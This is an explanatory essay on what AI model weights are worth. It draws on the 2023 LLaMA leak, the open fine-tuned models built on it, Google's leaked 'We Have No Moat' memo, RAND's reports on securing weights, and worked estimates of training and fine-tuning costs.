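# The 2023 LLaMA weight leak and open-weight releases as evidence on the value of model weights

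## What model weights are and why their value is disputed

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's permission or knowledge. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models from the American company Meta, leaked online. Since then many developers have published weights on purpose, including Chinese companies whose best models come close to the strongest in the world. Anyone may download these open-weight models, even when the developer keeps the training data and method private.

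These episodes help show how much a weights file is worth, and to whom. AI companies guard their unreleased files closely. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, the security chief of the AI company Anthropic, said he spent almost half his working week on "protecting that one file". Some researchers think the file contains the sum of everything its developer has invested, while others think it is a single product that will soon be out of date and from which its holder can learn little about making the next one.

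### How training produces the file

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The network takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again.

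Before training, the weights are random and the predictions worthless. Pretraining, the first and usually costliest stage, changes that. Developers collect and filter a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Training software then feeds the network passage after passage, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, …, x_T for the tokens of a passage, training lowers the quantity

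L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives high probability to the text that actually followed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the time for this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers often count the cost in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. The result is a base model. It has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but its habit is to continue a text, which is different from answering a question. (In looser use, a base model is any model that someone else takes as the starting point for further training.)

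Everything after that is post-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and the training process rewards the better ones, as judged by human ratings or, in areas such as mathematics and coding, by a program that checks the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that post-training needs a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of labour. It also reports that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. It therefore matters whether someone holds the weights of a finished model, which contain the results of both stages, or those of a base model, which contain only the results of the first.

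### What the file contains and what it lacks

Model weights are a large set of numbers. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, put frontier models in the terabyte range. The numbers are stored in arrays, which usually have names. One participant in a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, pointed out that the names, sizes and order of the arrays reveal much of the architecture, which is the fixed plan of layers and connections that the numbers fill in.

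Some of that plan may be missing from the weights. For example, the activation function, the formula a unit uses to turn its input into its output, is not trained, so it may not appear among them. The same participant suggested trying the standard activation functions. Another was much more pessimistic, guessing that if the design were novel enough, rebuilding the missing parts could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, took a middle position in the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo said that the architecture cannot always be fully worked out from the weights, but that such obstacles are "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights oneself. In practice, someone able to take the weights could probably take some of the code as well,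 and an open release normally includes the code for running the model.

The weights file lacks nearly everything that went into making it, including the training data, the filters that selected them, the training code, the scoring rules for reinforcement learning, the failed experiments and what the staff learned from them. These can account for a large part of a model's cost. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its model V3, and noted that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with an outside estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total spending on hardware. The hardware also served other projects, so the difference does not measure what the experiments cost, but it does show that the cost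 of a final run is a poor guide to the cost of learning how to do one.

### Capability now, or the means to build the next model

The case for treating the weights as the main prize is that whoever has them can skip the work of producing them. RAND's 2024 report describes them as the culmination of computing power, data and algorithmic improvements. A holder needs only the architecture and the hardware to run the model, not everything required to reproduce the weights. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million pays for more than 15 trillion tokens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, goes further, arguing that a thief bypasses the underlying research entirely and could wipe out what may be years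 of technological advantage.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, distinguish weights from algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning data or a recipe for reinforcement learning. They argue that a stolen weights file gives "immediate, deployable capability", because the holder can run and fine-tune the model with no further research. In their view, an insight gives a "generative advantage", because it carries over from one model to the next. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of rewarding answers that people prefer. Someone who had obtained it before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

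Only an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers to carry out a training recipe gets that advantage from it. Others can sell the recipe or use it to close a particular gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the value of a stolen insight depends heavily on who receives it, and that the threat therefore varies more for insights than for weights.

This last step most needs evidence. The distinction rests on reasoning about what each asset is, and the report's research was not designed to test it. The 20 experts RAND consulted discussed what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which defences would help. The report explicitly does not try to quantify the effect of any theft. The value of weights may well also vary widely depending on who holds them. A model that a small company could never have trained may be worth almost nothing to a laboratory that already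 has one as good.

The value of model weights also depends on when it is measured. The relevant figure is the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch at that date, which falls as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, a model that took $80 million of computation to train could be matched for about $10 million two years later, even if chip prices stayed the same. Banerjee adds in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty essay, that frontier weights have little extra value if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Nevo responds to this kind of objection that it depends on the thief's purpose. In a race between countries, a newer model does make an older one less valuable, though stealing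 the older one might still save the thief years. For someone who wants to do harm with a dangerous model, it is no less useful because a better one exists elsewhere.

### Four uses of a file and three kinds of holder

Someone who has a model's weights can use them in at least four ways, which require different resources. Much of the disagreement about the weights' value comes from failing to distinguish these uses.

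The simplest use of model weights is to run the model. This needs chips and some engineering skill, and it frees the user from the developer's prices, monitoring and rules. A hospital or a bank can keep its data in-house, an advantage that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists among the consequences of open weights. Each token costs little to generate, but running a model at scale is expensive. Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it would lack the chips to compete with OpenAI on price.

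A holder can also adapt the model by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models, or compressing it by storing its weights at lower precision. Each method produces a derivative model, one made by changing another model's weights. According to NTIA, such work typically takes far less knowledge and computing power than training from scratch, and the gap is likely to widen. Adaptation can add support for a language that the developer neglected, but it can also remove the model's safeguards.

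A model can also serve as a source of training data. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples, but that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher. Distillation does not strictly require the teacher's weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies have accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The firms could query those models over the internet. Having the weights would also give a developer the exact probabilities behind every token and remove the risk of account bans and usage limits.

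Finally, a holder can study the file to learn how to build the next model. The RAND distinction is weakest here. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the architecture "but not much else", except that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might repeat their contents when prompted. A reader of the essay doubted that this would work. Banerjee also considers a stolen model so good at AI research that running it speeds up the thief's own work, using the hypothetical example of a model that makes research five times as fast. In such a case, deployable capability would itself be a generative advantage.

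The value of model weights depends on what the holder can already do. Individuals, most companies and many university groups can only run a model or lightly fine-tune it. Training a replacement would cost more than they would consider paying, so their alternative is to rent access to someone else's model or do without one. Other organisations have the engineers, data and chips to post-train at scale, including long runs of reinforcement learning, but cannot pretrain a competitive model or choose not to. The weights spare them pretraining, the most expensive stage, and they gain more from this as post-training accounts for more of a model's final ability. A few laboratories have the chips, data, staff and know-how to pretrain a competitive model from scratch. Someone else's weights can save them money and time, but only to the extent that the model is better than their own. The lines between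 these groups are blurry, and a company can move from one to another within a year or two.

### Why leaks and open releases serve as evidence

Very little is public about what thieves have done with stolen frontier weights, which would be the natural evidence for settling the matter. Companies tend to play down breaches, as Nevo remarks, and a state that stole a model would face diplomatic consequences for showing it off. In 2024, RAND looked for cases in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, and found LLaMA and, arguably, a model from the French company Mistral. Leaks and open releases are easier to study because anyone can examine the download counts, derivative models, technical papers and products that follow. They also involve models good enough to be worth having. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the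 lag of advanced open-weight models behind the proprietary frontier at only several months. Nevo called the LLaMA leak "an interesting experiment", though not a major security event, since Meta was already giving the weights to almost anyone who asked. A public release is an imperfect stand-in for a secret theft, but it does test the RAND claim. If the claim is right, we should see organisations without training capacity build eagerly on released weights and then depend on the next release to advance, while laboratories that can train their own models study the published methods and mostly don't use the weights.

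## The LLaMA leak and the models built on it in the following three months

### A restricted release that lasted a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 2023), as a tool for researchers who could not afford to train large language models themselves. Anyone who wanted the weights had to apply for them. Meta would decide case by case on requests from academics, people affiliated with government or civil society, and industrial research laboratories, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta had reason to be careful, because three months earlier its researchers had put a science chatbot called Galactica online, then shut it down after three days of criticism over invented citations and offensive answers, as Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*.

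LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) compared it with three models whose weights the public could not get: OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion weights), DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion) and Google's PaLM (540 billion). LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. On common-sense reasoning tests, LLaMA-65B beat Chinchilla on all but one and PaLM on all but two. It trailed both by a few percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic and professional knowledge, perhaps because its training data contained far fewer books. On school mathematics problems it got 51% right, compared with PaLM's 57%. LLaMA was thus close to the best models with published results, but the released versions were unfinished because they had no post-training. Eleven days after the leak, OpenAI released the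 much stronger GPT-4.

Touvron and colleagues also disclosed most of their training method. They listed the sources of the training text, all public, and the proportion of each. They named every change to the standard architecture and the earlier model it came from, and gave the learning rates and batch sizes. Training the largest model took about three weeks on 2,048 chips. Meta withheld the training code and the filtered dataset, but a competent laboratory could have made its own versions. Most of the algorithmic insight was therefore public a week before the weights leaked, so whatever changed after the leak came mainly from the weights.

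On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Users of a torrent pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single website can stop the download. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly, and one user proposed adding it to Meta's own code page. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), found that the leaker had accidentally left in the torrent the personal download link that Meta had sent, which suggested that the leaker was an approved applicant and not an employee. Presser publicised the download link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes after starting work on a replacement, Presser had a full copy on a hosting service that charged nothing for downloads.

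Many of the first people to run LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser traced the problem to the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model choose words too randomly and didn't penalize repetition. Presser judged the model close to GPT-3 once those settings were changed. People who had the weights hadn't known which settings to use, and one experienced person supplied that knowledge within days.

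### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked for comment for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A spokesperson defended the release strategy and acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process. Meta also told Fortune (2023) that it would not give up its open research practice, but it tried to have the copies removed. In Meta's takedown notice (2023) of 20 March, a contractor asked GitHub, the main code-sharing site, to remove Presser's download program, and GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in that program's network of copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero told users of Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, about a similar request. These requests did not affect the torrent. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to keep LLaMA closed "felt a bit like Swiss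 cheese".

On 6 June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that the company should have known the model would spread (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They noted that LLaMA would write a message impersonating someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, his defence was that current systems could not do very much, and that superintelligent ones would call for a different policy.

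The leak pushed Meta toward releasing its models more openly, the opposite of what the leak's critics wanted. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Goldman that demand for the leaked model had surprised the company's leaders. Developers wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives urging them to release the weights, and the executives began weekly calls to debate whether to do so. By July, Meta had counted more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. On July 18 it released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use, though companies with over 700 million monthly users needed separate permission.

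Meta could tolerate the leak because it did not sell access to its models. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open releases would undercut a closed provider's revenue but not Meta's. The loss from a leak therefore depends on the owner's business as well as on the weights themselves, and Meta's calm response is weak evidence about what a similar leak would have cost OpenAI.

### What developers added in three months

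Most of the projects below added something the released LLaMA lacked: a way to run on ordinary computers, a tendency to follow instructions, or the ability to hold a conversation. A Google researcher's memo from that spring made their chronology famous, but the memo's version contains several errors. The table compares the memo's dates with those in the projects' own records.

| Project | Makers | Date in its own records (2023) | Date in the Google memo |
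|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Georgi Gerganov | 10 March | 18 March |
| Alpaca | Stanford University | 13 March | 13 March |
| Alpaca-LoRA | Eric Wang | 13–14 March | 13 March |
| GPT4All | Nomic AI, a start-up | 26 March at the earliest | 25 March |
| Vicuna | Teams from five universities | 30 March | 19 March |
| Koala | University of California, Berkeley | 3 April | 3 April |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers around the non-profit LAION | April | 15 April |
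| Guanaco | University of Washington | 23 May | (after the memo) |

Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, wrote *llama.cpp* (2023) to run LLaMA on a MacBook by storing each weight in four bits. By Gerganov's account, the first version took an evening to write. It handled only the smallest model, whose text usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens, but it meant that people no longer needed a data-centre chip to run LLaMA. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison's *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* compared what was happening to the burst of activity that followed the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The memo lists the demonstration of LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, before Gerganov's program, but the correct date shows that the program came first.

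In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA to follow instructions. For training data, they had text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, expand 175 human-written examples into 52,000 instructions with answers. Generating the data and fine-tuning the model cost less than $600 in total. Five students on the team compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The team warned that the test was small and that Alpaca stated falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003. They soon withdrew the public demonstration because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

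Within a day, Eric Wang published *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), which reproduced the result on one consumer graphics card in about five hours. It used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Other people soon made their own add-ons, and a later version of *Alpaca-LoRA* lists some for Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, French, Thai and Korean.

Other developers tried to improve the training examples. For *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) collected about a million question-and-answer pairs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, between 20 and 26 March. They discarded more than half and used the rest to train an add-on to LLaMA, then published the data, the code and a compressed model for home computers. The Vicuna Team (2023) used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website. It also raised the maximum length of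 training text to four times Alpaca's, which made longer conversations possible. A Berkeley team also used shared conversations to train Koala, and asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's.

OpenAssistant instead had volunteers write and rate the conversations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) released the dataset so that others could use it to align models with human preferences. In May, Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington used part of it to train Guanaco. Their method kept a model's weights in four-bit form during fine-tuning, so the 65-billion-weight LLaMA could be fine-tuned on a single professional graphics card.

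Nearly all of these chatbots depended on Meta's weights and, apart from OpenAssistant and Guanaco, on answers from OpenAI's models. Only well-funded laboratories had produced either. The chatbots' developers contributed cheap methods for combining the two, some of which were older than LLaMA. Researchers had described LoRA in 2021, and Alpaca's way of generating instructions came from a 2022 paper. According to Taori and colleagues, academics had lacked a strong pretrained model they could use.

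### What needed the leak and what did not

Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco all came from university groups that Meta's rules allowed to apply for the LLaMA weights, so these models could have appeared at about the same time without the leak. Taori and colleagues, who built Alpaca, credited Meta's release and asked the company for guidance before publishing their fine-tuned weights.

Hobbyists had no such route, because Meta's list of eligible applicants did not include private individuals. Some might still have been approved, if Meta gave out the weights as freely as Nevo recalled. But the number of approvals is not public, and the projects themselves contain signs of unauthorised use. The first version of *Alpaca-LoRA* loaded an unofficial copy of LLaMA from Hugging Face, and its to-do list included "better disclaimers" about using the model without permission. A later version included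 a disclaimer stating that the project contained no code for "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of the weights, a phrase that also appears in Meta's takedown notice. The next sentence suggested the same unofficial copy as an example of a model to use.

The leak also widened the audience for the university models. LLaMA's licence did not let researchers pass on Meta's weights, so *Koala*'s makers published only the changes. If θ_L stands for LLaMA's weights and θ_K for Koala's, they released the difference

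d = θ_K − θ_L,

and a user had to add d to a copy of LLaMA to recover Koala. The difference is useless to anyone without θ_L. In principle this restricted Koala to people whom Meta had approved. In practice anyone could find LLaMA, and somebody soon did the addition for everyone. Featherless' *Koala-13B-HF* (2023) dates a complete merged copy to 7 April, four days after Koala's announcement.

Companies faced a harder limit, since permission to do research did not let them build a product. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala all excluded commercial use, both because of LLaMA's licence and because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models. Anand and colleagues report that GPT4All, a LLaMA-based model from the start-up Nomic AI, gained over 20,000 stars (GitHub bookmarks) in a week, and that users then wanted a version for commercial work. Nomic repeated the training on GPT-J,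 an older model with a permissive licence. The new version did no better than other prominent open models, so Nomic went back to LLaMA for the next one, Snoozy. Snoozy averaged 65.3 on seven reasoning tests, compared with 58.6 for the best GPT-J version.

Snoozy was about twice the size and had extra training data, so the base model does not explain the whole difference. Still, Nomic had its own data, code and engineers, and returned to weights its customers could not use commercially because it had nothing comparable. This supports the idea that a weights file is worth most to organisations that can adapt a model but cannot pretrain one. LLaMA's advantage among small models disappeared within six months. By August 2023, a 7-billion-weight model that the American company MosaicML had trained from scratch and licensed for commercial use averaged 64.8 on the same tests, compared with 61.0 for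 LLaMA's 7-billion version.

### "We Have No Moat"

On 4 May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document that an anonymous person had shared on a public chat server. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) confirmed that the document was genuine and stressed that it gave one employee's opinion. The employee argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors, and that outside developers would overtake both.

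After LLaMA leaked, the author argued, a person with a good laptop could fine-tune a model in an evening, and almost anyone could test an idea for about $100. Improvements would accumulate, because one developer could add instruction-following and another could add dialogue on top without repeating the pretraining. A laboratory that trained a giant model from scratch would discard everything people had added to the old one. The author expected that many quick improvements to small models would eventually outweigh the advantage of size, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

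The author also argued that secrecy would not help, since researchers kept moving between companies and took their knowledge with them, and private individuals could ignore licences that bound firms. The author considered Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its architecture for free and it could put their work straight into its products. The author therefore recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models and try to lead the open community.

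Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting thing he had read about language models in some time. He concluded that being able to train large models from scratch was much less of an advantage than people had thought. Patel and Ahmad, however, wrote that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked accepted the memo's argument. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge in July that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, and that people should not take it too seriously.

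The evidence that open models nearly matched ChatGPT was weak even at the time. A chart in the memo gives LLaMA-13B 68% of ChatGPT's score, Alpaca-13B 76% and Vicuna-13B 92%. The figures come from the Vicuna Team, which had asked GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions and called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". The team added that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics and that GPT-4 was not very good at grading such answers. The memo's author conceded that the method was suspect but still described the best open models as "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Later that May, a group that included several of Koala's makers found in experiments that models of this kind had copied ChatGPT's style much more than its ability.

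The wrong dates somewhat exaggerate the pace, though it was still very fast. The chart puts Vicuna one week after Alpaca, but the gap was 17 days, the same as between LLaMA's announcement and Alpaca. More seriously, the memo measures how quickly fine-tuning closes a gap in chat quality and assumes that fine-tuning will also close the rest.

### The memo's forecasts in December 2026

The prediction about cheap adaptation came true. Companies, universities and hobbyists now routinely fine-tune downloaded models, and LoRA and four-bit storage are standard tools. Goldman reported more than 600 million downloads of Llama models by November 2024. When the company behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in 2026, Willison wrote that it was hard to overstate the effect of Gerganov's work on running models locally. But Gerganov explained in March 2026 that local models still often work badly as coding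 agents, because many separate pieces of software have to work together and something among them is probably subtly broken.

The memo was wrong about improvements accumulating on one set of weights. An add-on trained for one base model does not work on another, and developers were willing to abandon their old work whenever a better base model appeared. By August 2023, the best open model in the tests by Anand and colleagues was a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. It averaged 70.0, against 68.8 for the same makers' earlier model on the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, so the newer pretraining more than made up for having about half as many weights. Datasets and methods did carry over between base models. Nomic moved its training procedure from LLaMA to GPT-J and back, and OpenAssistant's makers applied their data to the open model Pythia as well as to LLaMA. This fits RAND's distinction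 between insights and weights.

For the same reason, the memo's author was wrong to call retraining "the hard path" and to expect small models to win. Small models have improved greatly, but the leading laboratories, including Meta, have continued to pretrain ever larger systems. When Goldman wrote in late 2024, Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips, about fifty times as many as it had used for LLaMA-65B. The memo's author also concluded that the community no longer depended on LLaMA once the chip company Cerebras had trained open models from scratch in March 2023. Nomic's return to LLaMA a few weeks later suggests that the community still did, because developers without training capacity depended on whoever would give them the best base model.

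Open models have not overtaken the closed ones either. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which do not publish those models' weights, and many people and companies pay to use them. This does not strictly refute the claim about customers, which applied only when a free alternative was comparable in quality. The best open-weight models are several months behind, and many buyers evidently think the stronger models are worth paying for. Buyers also pay for hosting and support, which the memo's comparison omitted.

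The claim "We have no secret sauce" is harder to judge. The author was right that knowledge spreads, since a lead of several months is much shorter than a company would want from a lasting secret. But the leading laboratories have stayed somewhat ahead for more than three years. They also have the most chips, and the public record does not show how much of their lead comes from computing power and how much from unpublished methods. The US agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling closed American models on a large scale. If the accusation is correct, open developers are training on the outputs of closed models, as they did in spring 2023, which counts against the author's claim that the laboratories need the open community more than it needs them.

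The forecast for Meta proved right for about two years. In November 2024, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Goldman that over 90% of the open models in use derived from Llama. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open weights, which suggests that the developers who built on Llama had little loyalty to it. Google followed the memo's main recommendation in February 2024, when it released small open-weight models called Gemma. OpenAI also published open weights in August 2025, but both companies have kept their strongest models closed.

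## What a weights file saves: a comparison of training costs

Developers who adapted LLaMA in 2023 typically spent a few hundred dollars each, building on pretraining worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Meta published enough figures about that pretraining for anyone to calculate the difference.

### The cost of training LLaMA

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, the total is

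C ≈ 6 × N × D.

*CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight coding model, derives the factor of six. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the network and does two more calculations of the same size at each layer, adding four operations. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs to correct the layer before. The rule leaves out the work of comparing the tokens of a passage with one another, which adds about 2% for LLaMA-65B.

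For the smallest and largest LLaMA models, the rule gives

7B: 6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × (1.0 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.0 × 10²² operations

65B: 6 × (65.2 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

Touvron and colleagues reported that each GPU processed about 380 tokens a second when they trained the 65-billion-weight model. At that speed, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 1.02 million GPU-hours, which is almost exactly the figure in their energy table. The table doesn't include prices, but MosaicML, a start-up that Databricks later bought, charged $2.50 an hour for reserved GPUs of the same type in spring 2023, according to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*. The last column below uses that rate.

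| Model | Training tokens | Operations (6 × N × D) | GPU-hours reported | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.0 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² | 82,432 | $206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.0 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,168 | $338,000 |
| LLaMA-33B | 1.4 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 530,432 | $1.3 million |
| LLaMA-65B | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1,022,362 | $2.6 million |

### The cost of adapting it

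Taori and colleagues turned LLaMA-7B into Alpaca in three hours on eight chips, or 24 GPU-hours. Pretraining LLaMA-7B took 82,432 GPU-hours, about 3,400 times as many. They paid less than $100 for chip time and less than $500 to generate examples with OpenAI's model, so most of their budget probably went on data. The Vicuna Team spent about $300 on chip time for its 13-billion-weight model, less than a thousandth of the cost of LLaMA-13B in the table. It would have spent about $1,000 without spot instances, which are spare cloud machines rented at a discount that the provider can take back at short notice.

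These ratios show how little computation adaptation needs, but they overstate what the file was worth to each team. A university group that would never have spent $200,000 on pretraining did not save that amount. Without LLaMA, it would have used a weaker open model, so the file was worth whatever the better model added to its research. A company that would otherwise have trained its own model does save the replacement cost, which is also the most it would sensibly pay for the file.

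### How LoRA and quantisation cut the memory needed

The Alpaca and Vicuna teams each used eight data-centre chips. Renting them for such short runs was already cheap, but anyone who wanted to fine-tune a larger model, or to work on their own machine, ran out of memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-65B needed more than 780 GB of memory, which works out at 12 bytes per weight. Two bytes hold the weight and two hold its gradient, a number indicating which way and how strongly to change it. The other eight hold two running averages that the usual training software keeps for every weight.

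LoRA removes most of the memory for gradients and averages. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the fact that the weights in a layer form a matrix, W₀, with d rows and k columns. Their method freezes W₀ and learns a correction to it, which it builds by multiplying two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, called the rank, is small. In a layer 4,096 wide, as in LLaMA-7B, a full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The software needs gradients and averages only for these smaller matrices. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and run the result at the original speed, or keep B and A in a separate small file.

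A low rank limits what fine-tuning can change, because at rank 8 the correction can move a layer's output in only eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs few directions, and LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on the four models they tested. On GPT-3 it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank 4 and add-ons for only some of the matrices, each adapted version took 35 MB of storage instead of the 350 GB needed for a full copy. Training became only 25% faster, because every token still had to pass through all the frozen weights.

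The remaining 350 GB was the frozen model, 175 billion weights at two bytes each. Quantisation shrinks this part by storing each weight in fewer bits. In the simplest version, the software takes a block of weights, finds the largest absolute value m in the block, and replaces every weight w with a whole number

q = round(127 × w / m),

which fits in eight bits. To use the weight again, the software computes q × m / 127. If m is 0.5, a weight of 0.1 becomes 25 and comes back as 0.098. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the rounding is much coarser. With 7 in place of 127 in the formula, the same weight becomes 1 and comes back as 0.071. One unusually large weight makes this worse, since it stretches the scale and pushes many of the others to zero. Developers therefore divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale.

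LLaMA-65B takes up about 130 GB at 16 bits per weight and 33 GB at four. To reduce rounding error at four bits, Dettmers and colleagues spaced the 16 possible values to match the bell curve that trained weights usually follow, putting more values near zero, where most weights lie. They also quantised the scale stored for each block of 64 weights, which saved another 3 GB.

QLoRA combines the two techniques. The frozen model stays in four bits, the software converts each matrix back to 16 bits when it is used, and training changes only the LoRA add-on. Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-65B in 24 hours on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory, producing the largest Guanaco model. That is 24 GPU-hours, compared with the million Meta used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a model half that size took less than 12 hours on a consumer graphics card.

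Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna team's 80 questions, but Dettmers and colleagues warned that such chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy. Their claim that four-bit storage does not reduce quality is based on more conventional tests, though the comparisons with full fine-tuning used much smaller models. They also found that adaptation takes some skill. LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when they put add-ons in every layer, which was not the usual practice, and training on 9,000 examples produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 less suitable ones.

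People still use QLoRA. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes using it on a single ordinary graphics card to fine-tune a language model to predict what a protein does from its sequence.

### What it cost to replace LLaMA

Several groups trained comparable models from scratch within four months of Meta's announcement, which gives a direct measure of LLaMA's replacement cost. Stanford, the Mila institute in Quebec, the start-up Together and others first assembled their own version of LLaMA's training text from Meta's description of it. Willison (2023) reported the release of this 1.2-trillion-token dataset, RedPajama, on 17 April.

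Two researchers at Berkeley then used RedPajama to train OpenLLaMA. They copied the architecture, learning rates and other settings from Meta's paper, so that the dataset was the only intended difference. Willison noted a first version on 3 May, when the 7-billion-weight model had been trained on 200 billion of a planned trillion tokens. A 13-billion-weight version was out by 19 June, according to The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023). The smaller model probably took around 150,000 chip-hours on Google's chips, which would have cost roughly half a million dollars at list price and much less with a bulk discount. The researchers needed outside computing power for the larger model, and Geng and Liu (2023), in *OpenLLaMA*, thank the company Stability AI for providing it.

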